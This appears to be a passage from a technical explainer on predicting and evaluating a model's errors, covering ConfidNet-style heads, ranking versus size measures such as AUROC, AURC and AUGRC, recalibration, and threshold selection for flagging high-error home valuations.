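Even with unlimited data and a perfect learner, these targets can rank cases differently. Suppose case A always has a loss of 1. Case B has a loss of 0 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise, for a mean of 2.

Squared-error regression gives A an estimate of 1 and B an estimate of 2. Pairwise training sees A with the higher loss in nine comparisons out of ten. If g is A's score minus B's, the expected margin loss is

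0.9 × max(0, 1 − g) + 0.1 × max(0, 1 + g)

This is 1.8 when B scores one point higher than A, 1 when they score the same, and 0.2 when A scores one point higher. It rises again if A's lead grows further, so the best pairwise estimator scores A exactly one point above B. The right-or-wrong target can rank either A or B as worse, depending on the threshold. If any loss above 0.5 counts as wrong, A is wrong every time and B is wrong one time in ten. If only a loss above 5 counts, A is never wrong.

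A lender who pays in proportion to the error should check B first, since checking ten cases like B prevents an average loss of 20, compared with 10 for ten cases like A. If the goal is to find as many errors as possible, however small, A should come first. The two goals conflict because B's losses are so lopsided. They don't conflict for the old town and the new estate, because a wider normal scatter gives both the larger average error and the larger error in most pairs.

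### Separate models, heads and joint training

The simplest architecture is a separate model, such as the random forests of Amoukou and colleagues, that receives the same input as the primary model. It needs no access to the primary model's internals, so a customer who can only send inputs and read outputs can use it. But it has to learn everything about the inputs from the recorded errors, unless it starts from a network already trained on similar data.

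A *head*, a small extra network, avoids this by reusing what the primary model has learned. It takes the primary model's features, meaning its internal representation of the input, and outputs an error score. The probes that researchers train on language models' activations are usually heads. The best-known example of a head is ConfidNet, introduced in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019). ConfidNet has five layers and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1.

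ConfidNet's training has two stages. In the first, the classifier stays fixed and only the head learns. In the second, Corbière and colleagues copy the part of the classifier that computes the features and adjust the copy to suit the head. They can't adjust the original, because that would change the predictions whose errors the head is learning to detect. The second stage brought a small improvement in their tests, but each image must then pass through two feature networks instead of one.

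Yoo and Kweon train the primary model and the head jointly, minimising the primary model's loss plus a constant times the margin loss. The head uses features from several depths of the network. For an 18-layer classifier, it averages the output of each of four blocks over the image, reduces each result to 128 numbers and combines the four into one score. The margin loss also changes the classifier for the first 120 of 200 passes through the data, after which Yoo and Kweon block this effect. Li and colleagues block it from the start because, they argue, the two models are solving different problems. They also use only the last block's features, which worked better for them.

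In joint training, the module learns from losses on the same images that the classifier is learning from. As the classifier memorises some of these images, their losses fall relative to the rest, so the module can learn an order that partly reflects memorisation. Neither version prevents this. Comparing pairs corrects for a change that affects all losses alike, but memorisation lowers some losses more than others.

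### ConfidNet's target and its successors

ConfidNet is trained with squared error to predict the *true-class probability*, the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer, rather than the loss directly. Suppose a classifier sorts homes into ten price bands, and for one home it gives 0.90 to a wrong band and 0.05 to the right one. The classifier's confidence is 0.90, but the true-class probability is 0.05. Nobody can compute the true-class probability for a new home, because its correct band is unknown, so the head has to learn to predict it.

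The classifier's cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of this same probability, so ConfidNet in effect predicts the loss on a different scale. The scale matters when losses vary. If the losses of A and B above are cross-entropies, A's true-class probability is always 0.37, while B's is 1 nine times in ten and almost 0 otherwise, averaging 0.90. ConfidNet would therefore rate A as riskier, as the pairwise method does, even though ConfidNet is trained with squared error.

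A true-class probability above 1/2 means the classifier was right, and one below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, means it was wrong. Between these values, the classifier could have been right or wrong. Corbière and colleagues found that the true-class probabilities of right and wrong answers overlapped very little in practice. They also proposed dividing the true-class probability by the probability of the predicted class, so that every right answer has a target of exactly 1.

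Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, point out that this ratio is also close to 1 for a narrow mistake. Their target keeps the value 1 for right answers and adds a penalty for wrong ones:

target for a wrong answer = t / (m + t + α)

Here t is the true-class probability, m is the probability of the predicted class, and α is a constant of zero or more. With ten bands and α = 0.1, three cases compare as follows:

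| Case | m | t (ConfidNet's target) | t/m | TCP_α target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, but hesitant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong by a little | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Wrong by a lot | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

ConfidNet's original target is the same for the first two homes. The new target for a wrong answer is always below 1/(2(1 + α)), which is about 0.45 here. When the answer is wrong, m is greater than t, so the target is less than t/(2t + α). That fraction increases with t, and t must be below 1/2, which gives this bound.

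This guarantee applies to the targets but not to the scores the head gives new cases. If the classifier is right on 70% of a group of homes that the head cannot distinguish, and slightly wrong on the other 30%, the best score the head can give them all is about 0.83.

Singh and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that identifies the raga (the melodic framework of a piece) in recordings of Indian classical music. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.995, against 0.851 for a head trained in the ordinary way on ConfidNet's target. Most of that gain came from a different way of filling the training batches, which alone raised the result for ConfidNet's target to 0.974. They had also tuned their settings on this dataset. A second task, detecting vocal ornaments, gives better evidence for the new target, because they kept the settings unchanged and it scored 0.958 to ConfidNet's 0.923.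 The trained head did not transfer to a second raga collection until they retrained it on a few labelled examples from that collection.

*ViLU*, which shares an author with ConfidNet, replaces loss regression with the right-or-wrong target, partly because users may not know which loss a model's developers trained it on. It works with models such as CLIP, which choose the caption that best fits an image. A photograph of an American Eskimo dog is easy to caption if the alternative is "container ship" and hard if it is "Siberian husky", so the estimator needs information about the captions as well as the image. ViLU therefore also gives it the features of the chosen caption and a weighted mixture of all the candidates. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adding the chosen caption raised the AUROC from 0.787 to 0.888. Changing the target from regression to right-or-wrong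 raised it by about 0.04.

The evidence conflicts on which of these two targets is better. Lafon and colleagues found that right-or-wrong did better on both datasets where they compared the two. Corbière and colleagues and Singh and colleagues found the opposite, and both argue that a graded target carries more information than a yes or no. How often the model errs does not seem to explain the disagreement. The extra information should matter most when errors are scarce, but the graded target also did better on the ornament task, where there was about one error for every two right answers. Errors were similarly common in the *ViLU* tests, where CLIP was wrong on more than a third of cases on average across the thirteen classification datasets. It seems safer to try both targets than to rely on either result.

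### Too few errors to learn from

A more accurate primary model leaves fewer errors for the estimator to learn from. A classifier that is 99% accurate makes about ten errors on 1,000 held-out cases. If half of those cases are used to choose thresholds, about five errors remain for training. If four of those five happen to be homes that sold in November, the estimator may learn to predict a higher risk of error for all November sales.

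An estimator can also get a low average loss by rating every prediction as correct. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained estimators for ImageNet classifiers with three losses, including cross-entropy and ConfidNet's. The estimators accepted nearly all of the correct predictions and nearly all of the incorrect ones. Luo and colleagues blame this on the shortage of errors and the difficulty of the images, and propose a loss that pushes the scores for correct and incorrect predictions further apart.

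The scores may still have been useful despite their result. With cross-entropy, a prediction counted as untrustworthy only if its score was 0.5 or lower. An estimator that gives some predictions a 30% chance of being wrong and others a 1% chance ranks them usefully, but they would all count as trustworthy at that cut-off. For ConfidNet's loss, the cut-off was one divided by the number of classes, or 0.001 for ImageNet's thousand classes, and very few predictions would fall below it.

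One remedy is to give errors a larger share of each training batch. The raga data had about eight right answers for every error. Singh and colleagues put 20 errors into every batch of 64, so they used each error nearly four times in every pass through the data. They also gave more weight to errors from classes with few errors. Simply duplicating the errors made the estimator worse than doing nothing, which they attribute to overfitting. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since their own batches also repeat errors. Training a separate head for each raga also failed, because each head had too few errors to learn from.

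Another remedy is to train the head on the classifier's own training data, as ConfidNet does. Corbière and colleagues compared this with holding out 10% of the data for the head. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve for errors, which is 100% when every error ranks below every correct answer. For a small network classifying handwritten digits, the head scored 57% with the training data and 33% with the held-out data. The classifier was more than 97% accurate on both sets, so it had memorised little, and the larger training set contained far more errors.

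On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the classifier was 96% accurate on its training data and 66% accurate on the held-out data. It made roughly 2,000 errors on the 45,000 training images and 1,700 on the 5,000 held-out images. With similar numbers of errors to learn from, the two heads did about equally well, though the head trained on held-out data did very slightly better.

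So training errors can be the better choice when the primary model has memorised little and there are very few held-out errors. Repeated splitting, as in DEUP, avoids this choice because every case can supply a held-out error. However, it requires fitting the primary model several times, which is easy for a random forest on house prices but often impractical for a large neural network.

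## Should it be judged on the order of errors or on their size?

Two people can reach opposite conclusions about the same error estimator if one checks the order of its scores and the other checks their size. Each common measure can mislead, and even the best possible estimator can score poorly on several of them.

### Measures of size

*R-squared* compares an estimator's squared error with that of a constant guess:

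R² = 1 − (estimator's mean squared error) / (variance of the actual errors)

R² is 1 if an estimator predicts every error exactly, 0 if it always predicts the average error, and negative if it does worse than that. The estimator that predicted errors of $10,000, $20,000 and $80,000 for homes whose true errors were $30,000, $60,000 and $240,000 has a negative R². In thousands of dollars, its squared misses add up to 27,600, compared with 25,800 for a constant guess of the average, 110. Its R² is therefore about −0.07, even though it ranks the errors perfectly.

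R² can also be low when the estimator is perfect. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1 for half of the cases and 4 for the other half. A perfect estimator of the squared error returns 1 for the first half and 4 for the second, because the remaining variation is chance. These estimates have a variance of 1.5² = 2.25. The variance of the squared errors is their mean square minus the square of their mean. The average fourth power of a normal error is three times its variance squared, so the mean square is 3 × (1 + 16)/2 = 25.5. Subtracting the squared mean, 2.5², leaves 19.25. The best possible R² is therefore 2.25/19.25, or about 0.12.

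This estimator is still useful. Errors larger than 2 in either direction occur in 32% of the cases in the noisy half and 4.6% of those in the quiet half. Somebody who could check only half of the cases would find 87% of these errors by checking the noisy half.

A greater contrast between the groups raises the ceiling, but it stays below 1/3. If M is the average variance and S is the average squared variance, the perfect estimator's R² is (S − M²)/(3S − M²). Noise of a different shape has a different ceiling. In the coin-toss example, where every home sold for a fixed amount above or below its valuation, a perfect estimator had an R² of 1. In practice nobody knows the ceiling, so an R² of 0.12 could be excellent or poor.

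The advantage, as Gollakota and colleagues define it, avoids part of this problem. An estimator's squared error is the sum of a chance part, which no estimator can reduce, and the average squared distance between its estimates and the true expected losses. Subtracting one estimator's squared error from another's cancels the chance part, so the difference shows which estimator is closer to the true expected losses, but not how close either is.

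The *mean absolute error* of the predicted loss is easier to read, because it is in dollars, and a few huge misses affect it less. However, it is lowest when the estimator predicts the median loss, not the average. For the three earlier homes with the same features and errors of $10,000, $10,000 and $100,000, predicting the average of $40,000 for each gives a mean absolute error of $40,000. Predicting $10,000 for each gives $30,000, which is a better score even though the predictions add up to only a quarter of the actual total. In the normal example, estimates of about 0.45 and 1.8 would score better than the correct averages of 1 and 4.

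When a model's predictions are either right or wrong, the usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, we group cases by their predicted error rate and average the absolute differences between predicted and observed rates, weighting each group by its number of cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates error scores for image classifiers, uses 15 groups of equal width. The ECE is zero for a constant estimator that predicts the overall error rate. It also misses overestimates and underestimates that cancel within a group. If 100 homes have a predicted error rate of 20%, but half of them have a true rate of 10% and half 30%, the group adds nothing to the ECE.

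The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of an error and the outcome, coded as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. It would detect the fault in that group because it measures both calibration and order. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to combining the two when the purpose is to rank cases, because better calibration alone can improve the score.

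### Measures of order

Spearman's rank correlation, which Li and colleagues used as a training target, compares the whole predicted order with the whole actual order, so it gives as much weight to the order of two nearly perfect valuations as to the order of the two worst ones. Even a perfect estimator can have a rank correlation well below 1. In the normal example, it reaches only about 0.35, because a noisy case has a larger error than a quiet one in only 70% of pairs.

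AUROC also has a ceiling. In the same example, the perfect estimator's AUROC is 0.73 if an error larger than 2 counts as wrong. Neither a low R² nor a modest AUROC therefore proves that an estimator is poor.

AUROC also leaves out how often the primary model is wrong. Suppose one model is 99% accurate and its error scores have an AUROC of 0.80, while another is 80% accurate and its scores have an AUROC of 0.95. The second model has the better ranking, but a user who relied on it would probably accept many more wrong answers.

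### Accepting the safest cases first

A risk–coverage curve depends on the primary model's errors as well as their order. To draw it, we accept cases one at a time, starting with the lowest error score. *Coverage* is the share of cases accepted so far, and *selective risk* is their average error. Each case can be scored simply as right or wrong or, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes, by any other loss, such as one measured in dollars.

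For the five homes in the earlier AUROC example, the bad valuations have scores of 0.4 and 0.9, and the acceptable ones have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

| Homes accepted | Coverage | Bad valuations accepted | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 0.40 |

The area under this curve (*AURC*) is the average of the last column, about 0.20, and lower is better. A perfect order would accept both bad valuations last and have an area of 0.13. A random order has the same expected risk at every coverage, here 0.40. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random order as a baseline.

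A wrong answer near the start of the order raises the selective risk at every later step, and it raises it most when few other cases have been accepted. With N cases, an error in place t adds

(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

to the area. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes the whole area as a weighted sum of this kind. Among 1,000 cases, an error in first place counts about eleven times as much as one in the middle.

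Traub and colleagues regard this as far too much weight on a few confident mistakes. Their alternative, *AUGRC* (the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve), divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, not just the accepted ones. An error's weight then falls in a straight line with its place in the order, so first place counts only twice as much as the middle. For right-or-wrong errors,

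AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For the five homes this is 1/6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4² = 0.12. It is the rate of accepted errors among all cases, averaged over every possible coverage. It is also half the chance that two randomly drawn cases are either both errors, or an error and a correct case with the error looking safer. (Traub and colleagues leave out the half, but their formula requires it.)

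Three ways of ordering 20 valuations show how the measures can disagree:

| | Places of the bad valuations | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order A | 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| Order B | 12, 13, 15 | 85% | 0.667 | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| Order C | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

Order C comes from a less accurate model and has a worse AUROC than order A, but its AURC is much better because order A has a single bad valuation in first place. Traub and colleagues found the same effect in real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking had the better AURC. Only a few of the other method's 446 errors caused this, and they were on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

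Whether early errors get too much weight depends on the use. A lender who accepts only the safest 5% of valuations without a survey would be right to avoid order A, but one who surveys only the worst 10% has little reason to care how the accepted valuations are ordered. An average over all coverages can't serve both, so *ShiftGuard* also reports the risk at fixed coverages from 50% to 90%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how a method can have a good overall area because it does well at 50–70% coverage, yet still be the worse choice at 80%.

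The choice of measure often affects which method ranks first. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on six image datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. Their comparison doesn't show which measure a given user should prefer.

AUGRC is most useful for comparing different primary models. It is 0.002 for the model with 99% accuracy and 0.028 for the model with 80%, so the more accurate model is far better despite the worse ranking of its errors. When two estimators predict the same model's right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC and AUROC always put them in the same order, because the model's accuracy is the same for both. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) makes this point about two scores for the same rare-disease predictor, and does not count agreement between the two measures as independent evidence.

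### The gap to a perfect ordering

The *excess area* is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering. For the five homes it is 0.067. It depends on the model's accuracy, although its inventors meant it to measure ranking alone. On a large dataset, a random order has an expected excess area of about −a × ln a, where a is the model's accuracy. That is 0.09 for a model with 90% accuracy and 0.31 for one with 60%, even though a random order is equally uninformative for both.

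In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot examine the same distance at each coverage. Their gap is the accuracy that a perfect ordering would have among the accepted cases, minus the accuracy that the actual ordering has. A perfect ordering accepts only right answers until they run out, so its accuracy is 1 up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess area. They attribute the gap to five sources:

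| Source | Example with home sales | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label noise | Identical homes, only some of which sell in time | Cleaner labels, if the noise is in the labels |
| Model limits | A model too simple to use the district | A stronger model |
| Ranking error | Riskier homes with lower error scores | A better estimator |
| Sampling noise | A test with only 50 accepted homes | More test cases |
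| Optimisation and shift | Unfinished training, or a changed market | Better training, newer data |

The perfect ordering in this definition requires hindsight. Suppose, as before, that a model answers yes for every home, and that 90% of flats and 50% of houses sell in time. At 50% coverage, a perfect order would accept only homes that go on to sell in time, giving 100% accuracy. The best order possible from the features accepts the flats, giving 90%, and a random order gives 70%. Of the 30-point gap between the random and perfect orders, 20 points are ranking error and 10 would remain even with the best possible estimator. Over all coverages, the best order has an excess area of 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a random one. An excess area above zero therefore doesn't by itself show that an estimator is poor, and neither does a low R².

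The division into ranking error and a remainder is exact, but splitting the remainder further into label noise and model limits doesn't work as printed. Rabanser and Papernot measure model limits by comparing the chance that the answer is right with the chance that the label is 1, and these are the same number whenever the model answers yes. If a model answers yes for every home and only 20% of homes sell, with no way to tell which, the gap at 20% coverage is 80 points. The formulas give 20 points for label noise and zero for both model limits and ranking error, so they total 20 points when they are supposed to bound the 80-point gap. Comparing the model with the best possible answer, which would be right 80% of the time, gives the missing 60 points.

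The dependence on accuracy also affects how to read their experiments. They tested two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The excess area fell from 0.107 for the smaller model to 0.082 for the larger, and they conclude that a more capable model reduces the gap. But accuracy also rose, from 59.6% to 74.5%. Random orders at these accuracies would have excess areas of about 0.31 and 0.22, so the smaller model's scores removed 65% of the random excess and the larger model's removed 63%. The larger model made fewer mistakes but was no better at ranking them.

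Their comparison of easy and noisy questions is more informative. The smaller model's excess area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random order has an expected excess area of at most about 0.37 at any accuracy, so the scores on the noisiest quarter removed at most 14% of the excess area expected from a random order.

### Changing the sizes without changing the order

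*Recalibration* adjusts a finished model's scores to match observed frequencies or averages. Tripling the predictions of $10,000, $20,000 and $80,000 makes all three right and raises R² from −0.07 to 1. AUROC, the rank correlation and the risk–coverage curve stay the same, as they do under any adjustment that always gives a higher score a higher new value.

An estimator that gets the size of errors wrong is therefore usually easier to fix than one that gets their order wrong. A modest number of labelled cases may be enough to fit a single curve from scores to average errors, but no rising curve can correct the order of two cases. That requires more information about each case, such as the district.

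*Temperature scaling*, the most common way to recalibrate a neural network, is almost order-preserving. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by a constant T. If z₁ is the highest logit, the confidence in the chosen class is

1 / (1 + the sum of e^((zⱼ − z₁)/T) over the other classes j)

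With two classes the sum has one term, and changing T can't reorder cases. With three or more it can. Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

| | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Case 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Case 2 has one close rival and one distant one. Raising T increases the distant rival's share, but it increases the combined share of case 1's two middling rivals more, so case 1 drops below case 2.

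Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be very rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument does not show that swaps are rare, because the order stays reversed after the crossing, in this example at every T above about 1.7. Experiments are needed to find out how often swaps happen. In their tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration and left the gap almost unchanged.

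*Histogram binning* can damage the order. It divides the scores into intervals and replaces every score in an interval with the observed error rate there. Suppose we divide the five homes' scores at 0.5. The two homes above it both get 1/2, and the three below it all get 1/3. These values match the observed rates exactly, but the bad valuation with a score of 0.4 is now tied with the two acceptable ones it used to outrank. Counting ties as half, the AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.58. A lender who could survey only one of the three lower homes would have to choose at random.

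### Does a small advantage guarantee a good ranking?

Nobody can compute the ranking error directly, because it depends on the true chance that each answer is right. Rabanser and Papernot propose to bound it with something measurable, the best advantage that any estimator in a class has in predicting whether the model is wrong. They claim that at every coverage,

ranking error ≤ √(2 × best advantage)

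This claim is false as stated, and its printed proof contains several errors. If it were true, someone who failed to beat the self-estimate could conclude that the model's ranking was nearly perfect.

The proof compares the cases that the best order would accept with those that the actual order accepts. It replaces correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the residual Y − h. Here Y is the label and h is the model's answer, both 1 for yes and 0 for no. The residual is −1 for a wrong yes and +1 for a wrong no, so the two kinds of mistake can cancel. Suppose the actual order accepts 100 homes with ten wrong yeses and ten wrong nos, and the best order would accept 100 others with no mistakes. Average correctness differs by 20 percentage points between the two sets, but the average residual is zero in both. Reversing the residual's sign wherever the model answers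 yes repairs this step.

The proof also loses a factor of 1/c, where c is the coverage, because the ranking error is averaged over only the accepted cases. At 5% coverage this factor is 20. The proof also assumes that the class of weight functions in the multicalibration theorem contains the one used in the proof, and it applies the theorem's upper bound to a smaller class of estimators than the theorem covers.

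The most serious problem is that the bound doesn't depend on the score used for ranking. The corrected model gives flats a 0.9 chance of selling and houses 0.5. Its self-estimates are exactly right, so the best advantage is zero. If a lender ranks the homes by random numbers, accuracy at 50% coverage is 70% instead of the possible 90%. The ranking error is then 20 points, even though the claimed bound is zero.

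A narrower result does hold. Suppose the model's own self-estimate provides the ranking, and the class of estimators is rich enough to include the true chance of a wrong answer given the features. Then

ranking error at coverage c ≤ √(2 × best advantage / c)

To prove it, let s be the self-estimate and q the true chance of a wrong answer. Let δ be 1 for cases that only the best order accepts, −1 for cases that only the actual order accepts, and 0 for the rest. The ranking error is the average of −qδ, divided by c. The actual order accepts the cases with the lowest s, so the average of sδ is zero or more. Adding it shows that the average of −qδ is at most the average of (s − q)δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that is at most

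√(average of (s − q)²) × √(average of δ²)

The average of (s − q)² is the best advantage, and the average of δ² is at most 2c because each order accepts a share c of the cases. Dividing by c gives the result.

The extra c makes a large difference at low coverage. Suppose a model's self-estimates are just under 10% for 50 homes and just over 10% for another 50, but the true error rates are 20% for the first group and 0% for the second. For the other 900 homes, both the self-estimate and the true rate are 30%. The best advantage is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, so the original claim would limit the ranking error to 4.5 points. At 5% coverage, the lender accepts the first 50 homes although the second 50 would have been best, so the ranking error is 20 points, which equals the corrected bound.

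A large advantage also doesn't prove that a model's ranking is poor, although Rabanser and Papernot treat it as proof. Suppose an overconfident model estimates its error rate at 5% for flats and 10% for houses, when the true rates are 10% and 50%. An estimator that returned the true rates would have an advantage of about 0.08, which is large. Yet the model already ranks flats as safer than houses, so its ranking error is zero. The advantage measures the size of the errors in the self-estimates, which can be large even when the order is correct.

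### When order is not enough

A lender setting reserves needs to know the size of the errors. If it sets aside the predicted $10,000, $20,000 and $80,000, it has $110,000 to cover errors of $330,000, even though the predictions rank the errors perfectly. The lender also needs sizes to decide whether a check is worth paying for. It can use a ranking to find the home that most needs a survey, but not to tell whether the expected saving exceeds the surveyor's fee.

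Comparing two models also requires error estimates on a common scale. Suppose two home valuation models each have their own error estimator, and a thatched cottage ranks among the riskiest tenth of homes for the first model but in the middle for the second. The first model may still be the better choice for the cottage if its worst errors are around $30,000 and the second model's typical errors are around $50,000.

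The same difficulty can arise between copies of one model. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides its data into five parts and tests on each, using a separate temperature each time. The area under a single risk–coverage curve for all the predictions can be quite different from the average area under the five separate curves. A confidence of 0.9 may correspond to different error rates at different temperatures, so confidence can rank errors well within each part but poorly across all five.

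A ranking can't give the average error, because halving every error would leave the ranking unchanged. Predicted sizes can, but an estimator that was right on average in the past may be wrong once the mix of cases changes. In the earlier example of a shift from flats to houses, an estimator that always returned the original average of $24,000 was calibrated at first, but it would still return $24,000 after the shift, when the true average is $40,000. To follow that change, the estimator has to be calibrated for flats and houses separately.

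## How does a threshold flag high-error cases?

Amoukou and colleagues choose two thresholds, q and q̂. A case counts as high-error if its true error is above q, and they flag it if its estimated error is above q̂. The two thresholds can be on different scales. For the estimator whose predictions were all a third of the true errors, a q of $60,000 would correspond to a q̂ of $20,000.

### Recall and false flags

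Labelled cases show how well a pair of thresholds works. If E is a case's true error and r is its estimated error, then

recall = (number of cases with r > q̂ and E > q) / (number with E > q)

FDP = (number of cases with r > q̂ and E ≤ q) / (number with r > q̂)

*Recall* is the share of high-error cases that the threshold flags (Amoukou and colleagues call it power). The *false discovery proportion* (FDP) is the share of flagged cases that have low error.

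For example, suppose a lender has 1,000 labelled valuations, of which 200 are high-error, and compares two values of q̂:

| | Higher q̂ | Lower q̂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | 150 | 200 |
| High-error cases flagged | 125 | 150 |
| Low-error cases flagged | 25 | 50 |
| Recall | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| FDP | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Lowering q̂ adds 50 flags, half of them correct, which raises both recall and the FDP. To keep the FDP below 0.2, the lender has to use the higher q̂ and accept the lower recall.

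Amoukou and colleagues search over pairs of thresholds, q and q̂. They take q from the percentiles of the true errors, starting at the median, and q̂ from the percentiles of the estimated errors. They discard every pair with an FDP above a chosen limit, usually 0.2, and keep the remaining pair with the highest recall. In their toy example, ten values of q and nine of q̂ make 90 pairs, and the selected pair has a recall of 0.72.

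### When the share of high errors changes

The FDP depends on how common high errors are. With the higher q̂, the lender flags 62.5% of high-error cases and 3.1% of low-error ones (25 of 800). If these two rates stay fixed while the share of high errors changes, the results per 1,000 cases are:

| Share of high errors | Flags | FDP | High errors among unflagged cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 61 | 0.49 | 2% |
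| 20% | 150 | 0.17 | 9% |
| 40% | 269 | 0.07 | 21% |

When the share of high-error cases falls to 5%, almost half of the flags are wrong, even though the estimator separates high from low errors as well as before. This is because there are fewer high-error cases to flag and more low-error cases to flag by mistake. When the share rises to 40%, the FDP falls, but unflagged cases are much more likely to have high errors. So a low FDP doesn't show that the unflagged valuations are reliable.

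The alarm that Amoukou and colleagues build on these flags depends on a different quantity, false flags as a share of all cases, which they assume does not increase in production. When they checked this on simulated and natural shifts, it held about half the time, and otherwise the increase was often less than one percentage point. An increase that small can still matter to a reviewer. In the example, when high errors fall from 20% to 5%, false flags rise only from 2.5% to 3.0% of all cases, but the FDP almost triples.

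### The test on four tabular datasets

Amoukou and colleagues tested the calibration on California house prices, bike rentals, home-equity credit data and a national health survey. They created weak subgroups by removing most or all of one kind of case from the training data, then simulated production by gradually adding the removed cases to the test set. For example, a house-price model trained on few older homes would start to receive many more of them.

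The error estimators had R-squared values consistently below 0.3, but an estimator with a low R-squared can still rank errors well, as the normal example showed. Recall ranged from 0.4 for the least accurate estimators to 0.9 for the most accurate, both on the calibration data and in simulated production. The FDP in production was almost always below 0.25 but reached 0.4 in some cases.

The search kept only pairs with an FDP below 0.2 on the calibration data, so the low FDP there is not evidence that the method works. The production results are better evidence because they come from new cases. However, wherever the returning cases raised the share of high errors, they also lowered the FDP, as in the last row of the table above.

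### Who decides what counts as a high error?

More seriously, the search chooses q as well as q̂. Random flags have an FDP of 0.5 if q is the median error, because half of all cases are then high-error, and 0.95 if q is the 95th percentile. A limit of 0.2 is therefore much easier to meet when q is low enough that many ordinary errors count as high.

Suppose a lender has 500 flats and 500 houses. Most of the flats have errors below $10,000, and most of the houses have errors between $15,000 and $25,000. But 25 homes of each kind have errors above $200,000, and nothing in the features distinguishes them. The estimator gives every flat one score and every house a higher one, so the only useful choice is to flag the houses:

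| q | High-error cases | Flagged among them | Recall | FDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median error | 500 | 475 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 95th percentile | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The search sets the threshold at the median. The resulting flags catch only half of the $200,000 errors, which is no better than flagging 500 homes at random, even though the search results look excellent.

This also makes the tabular results hard to compare. Each search could produce a different q, so a recall of 0.9 in one test and 0.4 in another may use different definitions of a high error. For an alarm, some freedom over q is reasonable, since an increase in moderately large errors may be worth knowing about. A lender deciding which homes to survey should instead fix q in advance, at an error large enough to cause trouble, and search only over q̂. With q fixed, lowering q̂ can't reduce recall, so the best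 choice is the lowest q̂ that meets the FDP limit.

### The best of many pairs

Choosing among many pairs on the same labelled cases also tends to make the chosen pair look better than it is. A pair with a true FDP of 0.25 that flags 150 of the labelled cases will have an observed FDP below 0.2 by chance about 6% of the time. If ten such pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be almost 50%. Pairs in a grid overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still higher than for a single pair.

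The simplest remedy is to check the chosen pair on labelled cases not used in the search. This removes the bias but leaves the sampling noise. If 25 of 150 flags are wrong in the new check, a 95% confidence interval for the FDP runs from about 0.11 to 0.24. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, this kind of noise is on the order of 1/√n, so halving it requires about four times as many labelled cases.

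### A guaranteed limit on errors among unflagged cases

Other methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, limit the error rate among the cases a classifier accepts, which here are the unflagged ones. The user chooses the limit and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The method sorts m labelled cases by confidence and uses binary search to look for the threshold, which takes about log₂ m steps.

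At each step, it computes the highest error rate that is still plausible given the errors among the accepted cases. If k of n accepted cases are errors, this bound is the value b that solves

P(at most k errors in n cases, if the error rate is b) = δ / (number of steps)

Dividing δ by the number of steps corrects for trying several thresholds. In the 1,000-case example, flagging 150 cases leaves 850 accepted cases, of which 75 (8.8%) have high errors. For δ = 0.05, the bound would be 10.6% if the lender had considered only this threshold. Correcting for the ten steps needed with 1,000 cases raises it to 11.6%.

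The guarantee assumes that the labelled and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. It holds even if the score is poor, but the classifier can then accept fewer cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the classifier's own highest probability as the score and set δ to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% while accepting 79% of the test images. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, they could accept only 21% with a 2% guarantee. The measured error rates on separate test images were all below their bounds.

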